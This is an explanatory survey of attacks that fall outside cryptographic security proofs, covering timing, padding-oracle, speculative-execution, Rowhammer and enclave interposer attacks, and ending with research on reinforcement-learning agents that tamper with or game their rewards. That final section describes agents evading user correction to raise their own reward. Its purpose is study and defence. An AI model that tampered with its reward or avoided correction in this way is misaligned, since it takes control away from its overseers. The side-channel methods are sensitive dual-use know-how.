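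In 2012 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues extended the approach to encryption schemes in general. They also defined two other goals of SSH's designers, hiding packet boundaries and resisting certain denial-of-service attacks. Their definition of confidentiality contained a mistake that allowed trivial attacks on every scheme. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues later corrected it, added a definition of integrity, and proved three newer OpenSSH modes secure. None of the three resists the denial-of-service attacks or hides packet boundaries from an active attacker.

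These models cover some timing attacks indirectly, because an attacker who is already told which check failed learns nothing more from a delay that reveals only that. They still leave out delays that depend on the key, like those Kocher measured. The models also start when encryption begins and take the state of the connection at that point as given.

### Terrapin: counters that did not start at zero

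SSH's sequence numbers start at zero when the connection opens, so they also count the unencrypted handshake messages that the two sides use to agree on keys. The 2002 and 2016 proofs assumed that both sides' sequence numbers were zero when encryption began. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that an attacker between the client and server can make their sequence numbers differ.

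SSH allows either side to send a message called IGNORE at any time, and the server's signature on the handshake does not cover these messages. Suppose the server will number its first two encrypted packets 3 and 4. The attacker inserts one IGNORE message into the handshake, so the client expects the first encrypted packet to be number 4. The attacker then deletes packet 3, the client accepts packet 4, and neither side detects the loss.

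The attacker can delete the packet that lists the server's optional features. Without it, the client may fall back on weaker signature algorithms or, in OpenSSH 9.5, turn off a defense against keystroke-timing attacks. In October 2023, 71.6 percent of about 15 million servers supported an affected encryption mode.

The attack affects two of the three modes proved secure in 2016, ChaCha20-Poly1305 and encrypt-then-MAC. Readers of the published proof had little sign of the problem, because the paper left out the pseudocode containing the assumption about the counters. The attack uses no error messages or delays. Like a fault attack, it changes a stored value that the proof treats as fixed, but it does so with ordinary messages.

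Counter mode, as Paterson and Watson analyzed it, resists Terrapin. Deleting a packet shifts the receiver's position in the stream, so the next packet decrypts to nonsense and its authentication tag fails to verify. In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) tested this resistance in a model where the attacker sets the sequence numbers. Four of SSH's eight modes fail even if the attacker sees only ciphertext. Counter mode fails if the attacker also knows the messages, although the forgery succeeds only about once in 2^32 attempts. AES-GCM withstands every version of the attack because it does not use the sequence number in SSH.

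OpenSSH responded by resetting the counters to zero when encryption begins and rejecting unexpected messages during the first handshake. These changes made SSH fit the models, whereas theorists had responded to the 2009 attack by revising the model.

### Padding errors in TLS

For many years TLS computed a message's authentication tag, then encrypted the message, the tag and some padding together. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk showed that this order is not safe with every secure encryption scheme, but proved it safe with CBC mode under certain conditions. His analysis left out the padding that fills the last block.

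In 2002, Serge Vaudenay published an attack that exploited the padding. In TLS, the last byte gives the number of padding bytes before it, and each of those repeats the same number, so valid padding is 0, or 1 1, or 2 2 2, and so on. The attacker sends a made-up block followed by the encrypted block they want to read. The receiver decrypts the second block and XORs it with the made-up one. If the last byte of the result is 0, the padding is valid, and the receiver then checks the tag. Otherwise it almost always reports a padding error.

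The attacker tries different values for the last byte of the made-up block until the padding error disappears. If this happens at 85, the cipher's output ends in 85, since 85 XOR 85 is 0. If the real preceding ciphertext block ended in 20, the last byte of the message is 85 XOR 20, which is 65, the code for the letter A. The attacker finds the other bytes in the same way, with at most 256 tries each. A 16-byte block takes at most about 4,096 tries, compared with 2^128 for guessing the whole block. Cryptographers use the term "padding oracle" for a receiver that reveals whether padding is valid.

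TLS encrypts its error messages, so an attacker could not read them. But OpenSSL skipped the tag check when the padding was wrong, so it replied sooner. In 2003 Brice Canvel and colleagues used this timing difference to recover a password that an email program resent on every new connection. Programmers responded by checking the tag in every case and treating a message with invalid padding as if it had no padding. The TLS 1.2 standard noted that a small timing difference remained, but described it as too small to exploit.

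In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton proved this construction secure, including its padding, provided the tags are long enough. In their model, every failure produced the same error.

### Lucky Thirteen

Two years later, Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson showed that the remaining timing difference was large enough to exploit. Their attack, Lucky Thirteen, relies on the tag function processing data in 64-byte blocks. The function adds at least nine bytes to its input, so an input longer than 55 bytes needs more than one block. The input includes 13 bytes of sequence number and header, which give the attack its name.

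Suppose the attacker sends a packet that decrypts to 64 bytes, of which the receiver takes 20 to be the tag.

| Padding the receiver finds | Message bytes left | With the 13 extra bytes | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, treated as none | 44 | 57 | 2 |
| 0 | 43 | 56 | 2 |
| 1 1 | 42 | 55 | 1 |

A slightly faster error therefore means that the packet almost certainly ended in 1 1, and the attacker can continue as Vaudenay did. The difference is one step of the hash function. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues put this at a few hundred clock cycles, which is well under a microsecond, and noted that measuring it remotely had required ideal network conditions.

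The attacker has to get two bytes right at once, so they must try up to 65,536 combinations and time each one repeatedly. AlFardan and Paterson, working from the same local network as the server, needed about 2^23 (eight million) connections to recover one block. If the attacker already knew one of the last two bytes, about 2^13 connections per byte were enough.

The receiver sent the same error message for every failure, as the fix required, but the delay before the message revealed which failure had occurred, as the separate messages once had. The 2011 theorem relied on programmers to make all failures look alike, and they had not fully done so. Paterson and Watson's theorem for SSH does not require this, because it proves security even against an attacker who learns which error occurred.

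### Letting the attacker fill in the details

In *Provable Security in the Real World* (2011), Jean Paul Degabriele, Paterson and Gaven Watson concluded that protocols can be open to attacks outside the scope of their proofs, and that provable security must develop to deal with them. The SSH proofs show how hard that is, since each new model came after an attack, and the more closely a model followed one program, the fewer other programs it covered.

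Rogaway and Stegers had proposed a more general method in 2009. They divide a protocol into a core, which the proof specifies exactly, and details, which it leaves open. Whenever the core needs a detail, such as an optional field or the text of an error message, it calls a separate procedure, and in the security game the attacker answers the call. The attacker sees and influences only what the core passes to that procedure. If the core is secure even then, it is secure however a programmer fills in the details.

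They tested the method on the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol, which uses public-key encryption for mutual authentication. They added places for the extra data a real standard would carry, and required both parties to finish with the same record of what they had agreed. The proof succeeded, but it gave a weaker guarantee than they expected. The attacker's chance of success could grow with the fourth power of the number of calls it made, though they suspected a better proof would remove this.

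Treating SSH's handshake the same way might have exposed the weakness behind Terrapin, since the attacker would control optional details such as IGNORE messages. This approach would not have exposed Lucky Thirteen, because the attacker in this game still receives no timings.

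## 2013–2026: Constant-time code and the hardware beneath it

After Lucky Thirteen, OpenSSL's developers rewrote the code that checks padding and tags so that its running time would no longer depend on the decrypted message. Kocher had warned in 1996 that such code is hard to write. In 2016 Juraj Somorovsky found that the rewrite had introduced a new padding oracle on processors with built-in AES instructions.

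Programmers call this style of code constant-time. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) gives the traditional definition, under which a secret must not affect which instructions run, which memory addresses the program uses, or the inputs to any instruction whose duration varies. The running time may still depend on public information, such as the length of a message.

These rules keep secrets out of branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions. They prevent timing leaks only if the compiler preserves these properties when it translates the program into instructions, and the processor doesn't let secrets affect timing in any other way. Since 2018, researchers have found compilers and processors that violate these conditions.

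### Writing and checking constant-time code

Suppose a program must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious program branches on the bit. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, give the usual replacement, which turns the bit into a mask of all 1s or all 0s and computes

(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

If x is 1100 and y is 1010, the mask 1111 gives 1100 and the mask 0000 gives 1010. The program performs the same operations either way.

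Constant-time code avoids table lookups that depend on the key, because the cache can reveal which memory address was read. When a cipher uses part of its key to choose a table entry, that entry moves into the cache, and another program on the same machine may be able to tell which entry it was by timing its own reads.

A verification tool checks the rules by comparing runs of a program. For each run, its model records the branches the program takes and the addresses it uses. The program passes if all runs with the same public inputs produce the same record, whatever the secrets. Square-and-multiply fails because the exponent 27 causes three multiplications and 17 causes only one. In 2016 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues published a tool that merges two copies of a program into one and proves that the copies never diverge when only their secrets differ.

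Other tools look for leaks while the program runs. Adam Langley's ctgrind uses Valgrind, a debugging program that warns when a branch or an address depends on memory the program never filled in. Langley marked the secret key as unfilled memory, so Valgrind warned about any branch or address that depended on the key. A tool like this can find leaks but cannot show that there are none, because it checks only the runs it is used on.

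A proof about source code covers the compiled program only if the compiler preserves the proven property. *Formalization of security* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs that the Jasmin compiler, designed for cryptographic code, and a slightly modified version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, both do so.

Even then, the proof is about a model of a processor, which usually runs one instruction at a time in program order and shows the attacker only a record of branches and memory addresses. The model doesn't include time, so two runs with the same record are sure to take the same time on a real processor only if nothing outside the record affects its timing. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) extends the proofs to programs that interact with the outside world, but leaves results about specific processors to future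 work.

### Spectre: instructions that should not have run

In speculative execution, a modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and executes the instructions on that path before the branch is resolved. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results.

Suppose a program checks that i is below 16 before it reads entry i of a list. If i is 1000, a processor that predicts the check will succeed may read an unrelated secret from beyond the list and use it as an address before the check finishes. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defenses, explains that the processor then undoes every effect the programmer could see, but not the changes to the cache. An attacker can work out the secret by timing memory reads to find what is in the cache.

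*Spectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrated this by reading the entire memory of a test program. The attack also worked from JavaScript, even though browsers are supposed to isolate a web page's code from other data on the computer.

The older proofs relied on the false assumption that only the instructions a program calls for can affect timing. Code that never uses a secret as an address in a correct run may still do so in a run that the processor later cancels, which those proofs do not cover.

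*Hardware-Software Contracts* proposed formal contracts that specify what a processor may expose, including during speculation. A program is constant-time only relative to a particular contract. The tools of the time checked what the paper calls "vanilla" constant time, which ignores speculation. The paper also found that two leading hardware defenses offered a guarantee that was inadequate for cryptography. The guarantee protects data that a program would never read in a correct run, but a cryptographic program has to read its key.

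Researchers are still getting around the defenses that processor makers added against Spectre. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reported that two MIT researchers had read a Linux password file in 18 minutes by exploiting the few nanoseconds between when a processor clears its state and when it uses it. AMD issued a fix, and Intel paid a bounty. A month later, Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, described an attack by the VUSec research group on the compilers that browsers and operating systems use to translate code while it runs.

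### Hertzbleed: a clock that depends on the data

Power analysis normally requires access to the device. Hertzbleed, announced in June 2022, lets an attacker get some of the same information by timing a remote server.

Processors adjust their clock speed to stay within limits on power and heat. Since power use depends on the data, clock speed can too. According to *Hertzbleed Attack*, the same program may take a different time to compute 2022 + 23823 than 2022 + 24436. Both sums take the same number of clock cycles, but the cycles differ in length. Constant-time programming assumes that the time taken by a fixed number of cycles does not depend on secrets.

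The researchers recovered complete keys remotely from two constant-time implementations of SIKE. They sent inputs that made the server compute with unusual zeros, which changed its power use and, in turn, its timing. A mathematical attack broke SIKE itself later that year. In 2023 the researchers reported that constant-time versions of other schemes, including the widely used signature scheme ECDSA, were also affected.

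Dark Reading's *'Hertzbleed' Side-Channel Attack Threatens Cryptographic Keys for Servers* quotes Intel's Jerry Bryant, who did not believe the attack was "practical outside of a lab environment". He added that software with defenses against power analysis was not vulnerable. If he is right, a server may still need masking or similar protection, which engineers developed for smart cards.

Neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its processors' microcode. Turning off the feature that raises the clock speed stops the leak on most systems, but it slows the processor considerably. Cloudflare and Microsoft instead made their SIKE software reject the harmful inputs, which slowed decryption by 5 and 11 percent respectively.

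### GoFetch: data treated as addresses

To save time, processors also fetch data into the cache before a program reads it. An ordinary prefetcher predicts the next address from the previous ones. The one in Apple's M-series chips also examines the data, and if a value looks like a memory address, it fetches whatever is stored there.

Constant-time code assumes that a processor uses only the addresses a program gives it. Some chips break this assumption. Even if a program handles a secret purely as a number, as the rules require, the chip may use that number as an address. In *GoFetch* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues used this behavior to extract keys from constant-time code. They chose inputs that made an intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about part of the key was right, then checked through the cache whether the chip had fetched anything.

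They recovered keys on M1 chips from OpenSSL's Diffie–Hellman code, the Go language's RSA code, and two quantum-resistant schemes, Kyber and Dilithium. M2 and M3 chips behaved similarly. Intel's 13th-generation processors also have such a prefetcher, but it was more selective and the attack did not work on it. By December 2024 the researchers had found other ways to make it leak.

According to the attack's website, *GoFetch*, a program can turn the prefetcher off on M3 chips by setting a control bit for data-independent timing. Intel has a similar setting. In April 2024, somebody found a bit that works on M1 and M2, but Apple's operating system did not support it at the time. These settings make explicit part of what the processor guarantees about timing, but a program has to enable them. Blinding also protects some schemes, because it stops the attacker from controlling the intermediate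 values.

### Compilers that put the branches back

An ordinary compiler must preserve a program's output but not its running time. Schneider and colleagues found that compilers recognize what arithmetic like the mask formula computes and replace it with the branch the programmer had avoided.

"Breaking Bad: How Compilers Break Constant-Time Implementations" tested eight well-known cryptographic libraries, compiled for six kinds of processor with many versions of GCC and LLVM. The researchers ran 44,604 tests on 6,608 compiled programs. Each test ran a cryptographic function with different keys and compared the branches taken and the memory addresses accessed. They found leaks on every kind of processor, with both compilers and at every optimization level. They reported problems to the developers of five of the libraries, though some of these problems were already in the source code. The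 developers of one affected library had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks.

The true number is probably higher, since each test used only eight runs. But Schneider and colleagues did not check which leaks an attacker could exploit, and some may be harmless. The most common processors were less affected, which they attributed to developers paying them more attention.

Schneider and colleagues say that developers rarely use compilers that preserve constant-time code, because these compilers support few processors and often require expert help. *FreeSBee* (2026) presents another constant-time compilation pipeline. *DALC-CT* (2026) instead examines traces of the compiled code.

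### KyberSlash: one division in a proven scheme

Kyber lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST chose it in 2022 and later standardized it as ML-KEM. Its security proof assumes that it is hard to solve a more structured version of Regev's problem, in which the equations contain small errors. Almeida and colleagues have since checked that proof with the proof assistant EasyCrypt.

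Kyber does its arithmetic modulo 3329. It represents a message bit of 0 as the number 0 and a bit of 1 as 1665, about half of 3329. Small errors shift the number, so the receiver must decide which of the two values it is closer to. The official reference code doubled the number, added 1664, divided by 3329, dropped the remainder and kept the last binary digit. For example, 1700 becomes 5064 / 3329, which gives 1, and 40 becomes 1744 / 3329, which gives 0.

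On many processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, and here the number being divided depended on the secret key. The code had no branches or memory addresses that depended on secrets, and its programmers could reasonably expect the compiler to replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication. A programmer who checked the compiled code would often have seen that it did. But GCC generally kept the division when set to produce smaller programs, a common setting for small devices.

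In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) exploited this division and a second, similar one. The receiver decrypts a ciphertext, re-encrypts the result, and checks that the two ciphertexts match. If they don't, it returns a fake key that looks random, so the attacker cannot tell that the ciphertext failed the check. The second division was in the re-encryption step, and its timing let the attacker test what an altered ciphertext had decrypted to.

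| Leak | Processor | Decryptions timed | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the message | Cortex-A7, in a Raspberry Pi 2 | 1,835,008 | 10 of 10 |
| Encrypting it again | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | 24,576 | 10 of 10 |
| Encrypting it again | Cortex-A55 | 36,864,000 | 1 of 1 |

The attack took two to four hours on the Raspberry Pi and under four minutes on the microcontroller. The security proof is still correct because it assumes an attacker who may submit any ciphertext and receive the resulting key, real or fake, but never learns how long the receiver took.

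Developers quickly patched their libraries. Bernstein and colleagues also modified Valgrind to report variable-time instructions that handle secrets, ran it on more than 1,000 implementations of cryptographic functions, and found other possible leaks. The study by Schneider and colleagues would have missed KyberSlash because it covered only branches and addresses.

### AI systems that write and search for leaks

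AI systems now write much of the code in which such leaks occur. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) examined a password check that an AI agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The secure version does a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that the reply takes about as long as any other. The agent's version gave the right answers but skipped the fake check, so an attacker could use the difference in reply times to find out which usernames existed.

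Other researchers use language models to look for leaks. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AgentSCA, a system in which a model reads a description of the hardware, writes a measurement program, and improves it using the statistical results. The survey concludes that such agents reduce the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) also uses language-model agents to discover leaks automatically. A defender can run the same search before releasing a product, but finding a leak in a processor does not make it possible to change those already in use.

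### Rowhammer: reading that changes memory

Software also relies on memory to return what it stored. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows. The cells are so small and close together that the repeated reads make nearby cells lose charge before the next refresh. Of the 129 memory modules they tested, 110 had such errors, in some cases after only 139,000 reads.

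An attack later known as Rowhammer changes data in memory by repeatedly reading nearby locations. An operating system can block a program from writing to another program's memory, but this protection works only if reading one location leaves the others unchanged. Rowhammer lets software cause faults that would otherwise require heating a chip or disturbing its power supply.

In 2016 Kaveh Razavi and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip a bit in an RSA public key that another virtual machine used for checking logins. The altered modulus is usually much easier to factor than the original. In a toy case, flipping one bit of 55 gives 53, which is prime, so anyone can compute a matching secret exponent. Once the attacker has the secret exponent for the altered key, the victim accepts signatures made with it. This attack falls outside the forgery game used in security proofs, which assumes that the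 verifier has the correct public key.

Whether a bit flips also depends on the bits around it. In 2020 Andrew Kwong and colleagues used this dependence to read secret data stored next to their own memory, including an RSA key from OpenSSH. Memory that corrects single-bit errors did not prevent the attack, because correcting an error took a measurable amount of time.

Manufacturers responded with chips that refresh the rows next to heavily used ones, but researchers found access patterns that these defenses missed. In 2025 a group from ETH Zurich and Google caused bit flips in all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules it tested from SK Hynix. A 2024 revision of the DDR5 standard added a more systematic defense that has the chip count how often each row is used.

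### Trusted execution environments and a board under the memory

A company that rents a cloud server has to trust whoever runs it. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature meant to reduce the need for this trust. It isolates a program from the server's operating system, encrypts the program's memory, and gives remote users an attestation, a signed statement of what is running and on what kind of hardware. Intel sells this protection as SGX and TDX, AMD as SEV-SNP, and Nvidia as Confidential Computing.

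Memory chips are outside the processor, so an attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues tracked what a protected program was doing by observing memory addresses, which the processor did not encrypt. The equipment for such attacks reportedly cost about $170,000, but in *Poster* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their own from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

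The encryption had also become weaker. Early versions of SGX protected at most 512 megabytes of memory and detected changes to it. Server versions have to protect up to a terabyte, so Intel dropped these checks and switched to deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows what some ciphertexts stand for can build a dictionary and recognize them later.

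Researchers published three interposer attacks in the fall of 2025. Battering RAM used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. The module redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can read and change protected data. WireTap only observes memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Both attacks worked on the older DDR4 memory.

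TEE.fail, an attack by Chuang and colleagues, extended WireTap to DDR5 memory. It recovered the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, from machines that Intel rated as fully up to date. An attacker with these keys can run a program without protection and send the user a valid attestation that it is protected. The researchers also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from somebody else's graphics processor.

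On AMD hardware, TEE.fail recovered signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code. Constant-time rules hide which addresses a program uses but allow secret values to pass through memory. Because the memory encryption was deterministic, the attacker could see when two of those values were the same.

### What the manufacturers excluded and what customers expected

Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attacks worked. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, for the same reason. Replying to the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) said it would not register a vulnerability and that a 2021 publication had already described the limits of its memory encryption. It added that newer chips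 have an integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM.

Many customers had a different impression. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, collected their public statements.

| Organization | What it said about the protection |
|---|---|
| Signal, a messaging service | Keys never leave the processor, so the server's owners cannot get them |
| Meta | It protects against anyone with physical access to the hardware |
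| Anthropic | It includes protections against physical attacks |
| Nvidia | It protects against anyone with physical access to the servers |

Goodin counted more than a dozen other statements that were similarly confusing, misleading or false. Meta told him that WhatsApp had additional protection that would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers. The security researcher HD Moore was surprised that the manufacturers would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

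The manufacturers have a reasonable case, because every security guarantee has a limit and they had published theirs. Intel also told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks would make servers significantly more expensive. Large data centers have guards and locked doors, and Nvidia said that such physical controls reduce the risk.

These controls do not help if the person running the server is the attacker. Some blockchain networks admitted any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it was. One of them, Secret Network, gave every such machine a master key to its users' private data, and Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract it. By then, the network had responded to WireTap by no longer admitting new machines and restricting itself to a list of known ones. The researchers also attacked BuilderNet. Flashbots, which develops it, replied that the researchers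 had tested a copy in a laboratory and that its threat model already accounted for such attacks.

Vendors sometimes fix attacks they have declared out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that was outside the threat model because it required physical access, but AMD released updates for it in December 2025. Cost and feasibility probably explain some of why vendors fix certain out-of-scope attacks and not others, because a firmware update cannot replace the memory encryption built into a chip.

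AMD also treats many software-only attacks as out of scope. Its *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* excludes a set of them and recommends that developers use constant-time algorithms. Following that advice would not have protected a customer from TEE.fail, which AMD excluded for separate reasons.

Intel and the blockchain companies have since worked on ways to verify where a server is. Flashbots designed an attestation that combines a statement from the chip maker with one from the data center's operator, and Intel announced a similar endorsement. This makes it harder to pass off a machine in someone's basement as a cloud server, but users again have to trust the operator, which the technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

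*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer that makes the memory silently drop a write. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, this was enough to forge attestations.

Other recent attacks need no extra hardware and fall within what the manufacturers promise to prevent. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines on a server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can redirect the security processor's memory accesses to a device it controls while SEV-SNP starts up. The startup checks pass even though the memory protections are never set up, so the hypervisor can read and change the virtual machine's memory. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software uses data left in the cache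 to read a protected virtual machine's state. AMD registered it as a vulnerability.

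## 2002–2022: Agents able to change their own reward

An automated search can exploit a physical channel that its designers overlooked, even without an attacker. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency. A computer generated random ways of connecting ten transistors, set up each design on a reconfigurable circuit board, and measured its output. It then combined and altered the best designs to make the next generation. A design scored well if its output was strong, steady and close to 25 kHz. Transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so Layzell rewarded strong signals even if they were only noise, to give the search some early success to build on.

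Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby PCs, and these signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds each measurement took. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Below 60 Hz, Layzell gave circuits points only for signal strength, not frequency, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not count as oscillation. The rule did not exclude signals from the PCs. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

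Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because the programmer would have had to specify in advance every way the circuit could interact with its environment. The real circuits were exposed to whatever was in the room. A modeled interface has the same limitation as a simulation, because it includes only the interactions someone specified.

These circuits had no goals and could not alter their own scores. AI theorists were soon considering programs that might do both.

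### Self-modifying programs and the delusion box

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of agents changing their own reward, in 2007. He was designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward, which they could change to return the highest possible number. His solution was for the program to evaluate possible futures with its present reward function, including futures in which that function has changed.

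In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others. An agent that maximizes reward programs the box to show the maximum reward. After that, only its own destruction could lower its reward, so all it has left to do is survive. Ring and Orseau also considered agents that try to reach a goal, to predict their observations, or to gain knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it made up.

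*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized agents, includes a small version of this problem. The agent moves around a grid collecting rewards, and one tile lets it modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10^16 (the largest whole number the software handles reliably), which is more than it could ever collect through ordinary play.

Researchers often call this behavior wireheading, a name associated with experiments such as one in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in the pleasure centers of rats. The rats pressed a lever for stimulation and even forgot to eat and sleep. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. The paper calls wireheading especially worrying when a person provides the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm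 that person.

One early proposal changed how the agent uses reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should value instead of as the thing to maximize. They also used a rule about the agent's beliefs to restrict its actions, so the designer does not have to list which actions count as wireheading.

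### When any reading may be wrong

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the world to a new state and each state has a reward. The standard model assumes the agent receives this reward unaltered.

In 2017 Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their corrupt-reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward, but the agent sees only a reading that may be wrong. The agent's performance depends on the true rewards.

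The main negative result of "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" is that without further assumptions, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose an agent has ten steps to spend in two rooms, and the reward reading is 1 in both. In one possible world, the true reward is 1 in room A and 0 in room B. In another, it is the other way round. The agent gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends x steps in room A, it earns x in one world and 10 − x in the other, out of a possible 10 in each. It therefore falls short by at least 5 in one of the worlds, while the worst possible agent falls short by 10. The general theorem is that if any reading may be wrong in any way, no agent can guarantee losing less than half as much as the worst one.

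Ishai and colleagues could not let an attacker read every wire in a chip, and similarly, a designer who wants a guarantee here has to limit the corruption somehow. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues showed that it helps if the agent can learn about a state's reward from a source other than that state, because the agent then doesn't have to rely only on a sensor that may be broken there. Experimenters took up this idea, called decoupled feedback, in 2020.

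### Agents inside the world they act on

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and interacts with it only through a screen and a controller. Emmy acts in the real world and is made of the same material as everything around her, so her actions can change her own body, memory and reasoning.

Alexei's screen and controller are a modeled interface. Most theories of reinforcement learning describe an agent like him, whose reward arrives from outside. A robot or a program running on a real computer is an embedded agent, like Emmy, and the hardware that computes its reward is part of the world it can act on. Demski and Garrabrant discuss several difficulties of being embedded, including reward tampering and the problem of reasoning about a world larger than the agent itself.

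Even in a video game, the player may be able to change the program that keeps score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable enough agent could use this bug to set its score directly.

### Tampering and gaming

In the first version of their paper, released in 2019, Everitt and colleagues looked for agent designs that have no incentive to tamper. They distinguish the intended reward function, which rewards what the designer wants, from the implemented one, usually a program on a nearby computer. An agent can get undeserved reward in three main ways.

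| Behavior | What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the reward function | The program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it | An agent that receives wireless updates writes its own, which always pays the maximum |
| Tampering with the inputs | The information that reaches the reward function | A self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving |
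| Gaming | Nothing in the reward process | An agent seeks out situations that the reward function overpays by mistake |

The boundary between gaming and input tampering is unclear. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, but they also call input tampering a variety of gaming in which an intact reward function receives false information. An agent tampers with an input if it changes the relationship between the world and the input by more than the designer intended. Putting a picture in front of a camera is therefore tampering, while turning the camera is normally acceptable.

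By these definitions, the evolved radio was a case of gaming. The equipment measured the circuit's output as intended, but the formula rewarded any strong, steady signal, regardless of its source. Layzell could have fixed that by changing the formula. A better formula doesn't solve tampering, though, if the agent can replace it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction and concludes that, to prevent wireheading, the agent must not control its reward signal or be able to gain control of it.

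### What a diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has an incentive to tamper. A diagram has a node for each action, each state of the world and each reward. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first can directly affect the second.

An agent has an incentive to change something to gain reward only if its actions can affect that thing and that thing can affect its reward. In the diagram, this means a path of arrows leads from an action, through the thing, to a reward. If an accurate diagram has no such path, the agent has no such incentive, however capable it is.

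A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one quantity may depend on another. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it, even though the diagram still has a path through the reward function.

The diagram for a standard agent has a path from an early action, through the later reward function, to the later reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that such an agent *may* have an incentive to tamper. They use a small grid to show that it sometimes does.

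### Rocks and diamonds

The agent in this grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are a = 1 and b = −1. The implemented reward function starts with these values swapped. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both. Two other tiles represent the reward function's memory, and stepping on either changes the sign of a or b.

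Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the agent has time to push any or all of them into the goal area. A standard agent maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, so it avoids the user, steps on the tile that sets the parameter *a* to 1, and pushes all three objects into the goal area. It then receives a reward of 3 per step, although the intended function would give it −1.

Schmidhuber's idea, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimization, removes the incentive to do this. At time k, the agent imagines possible futures and adds up their rewards using the function it has at time k:

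R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; θ_k) + …

Here S is the state of the world and θ_k stands for the values of a and b at time k. The standard agent would use θ_{k+1}, θ_{k+2} and so on, which it can influence. The current-reward agent gains nothing by making a future reward function return higher values, because its sum doesn't use that function.

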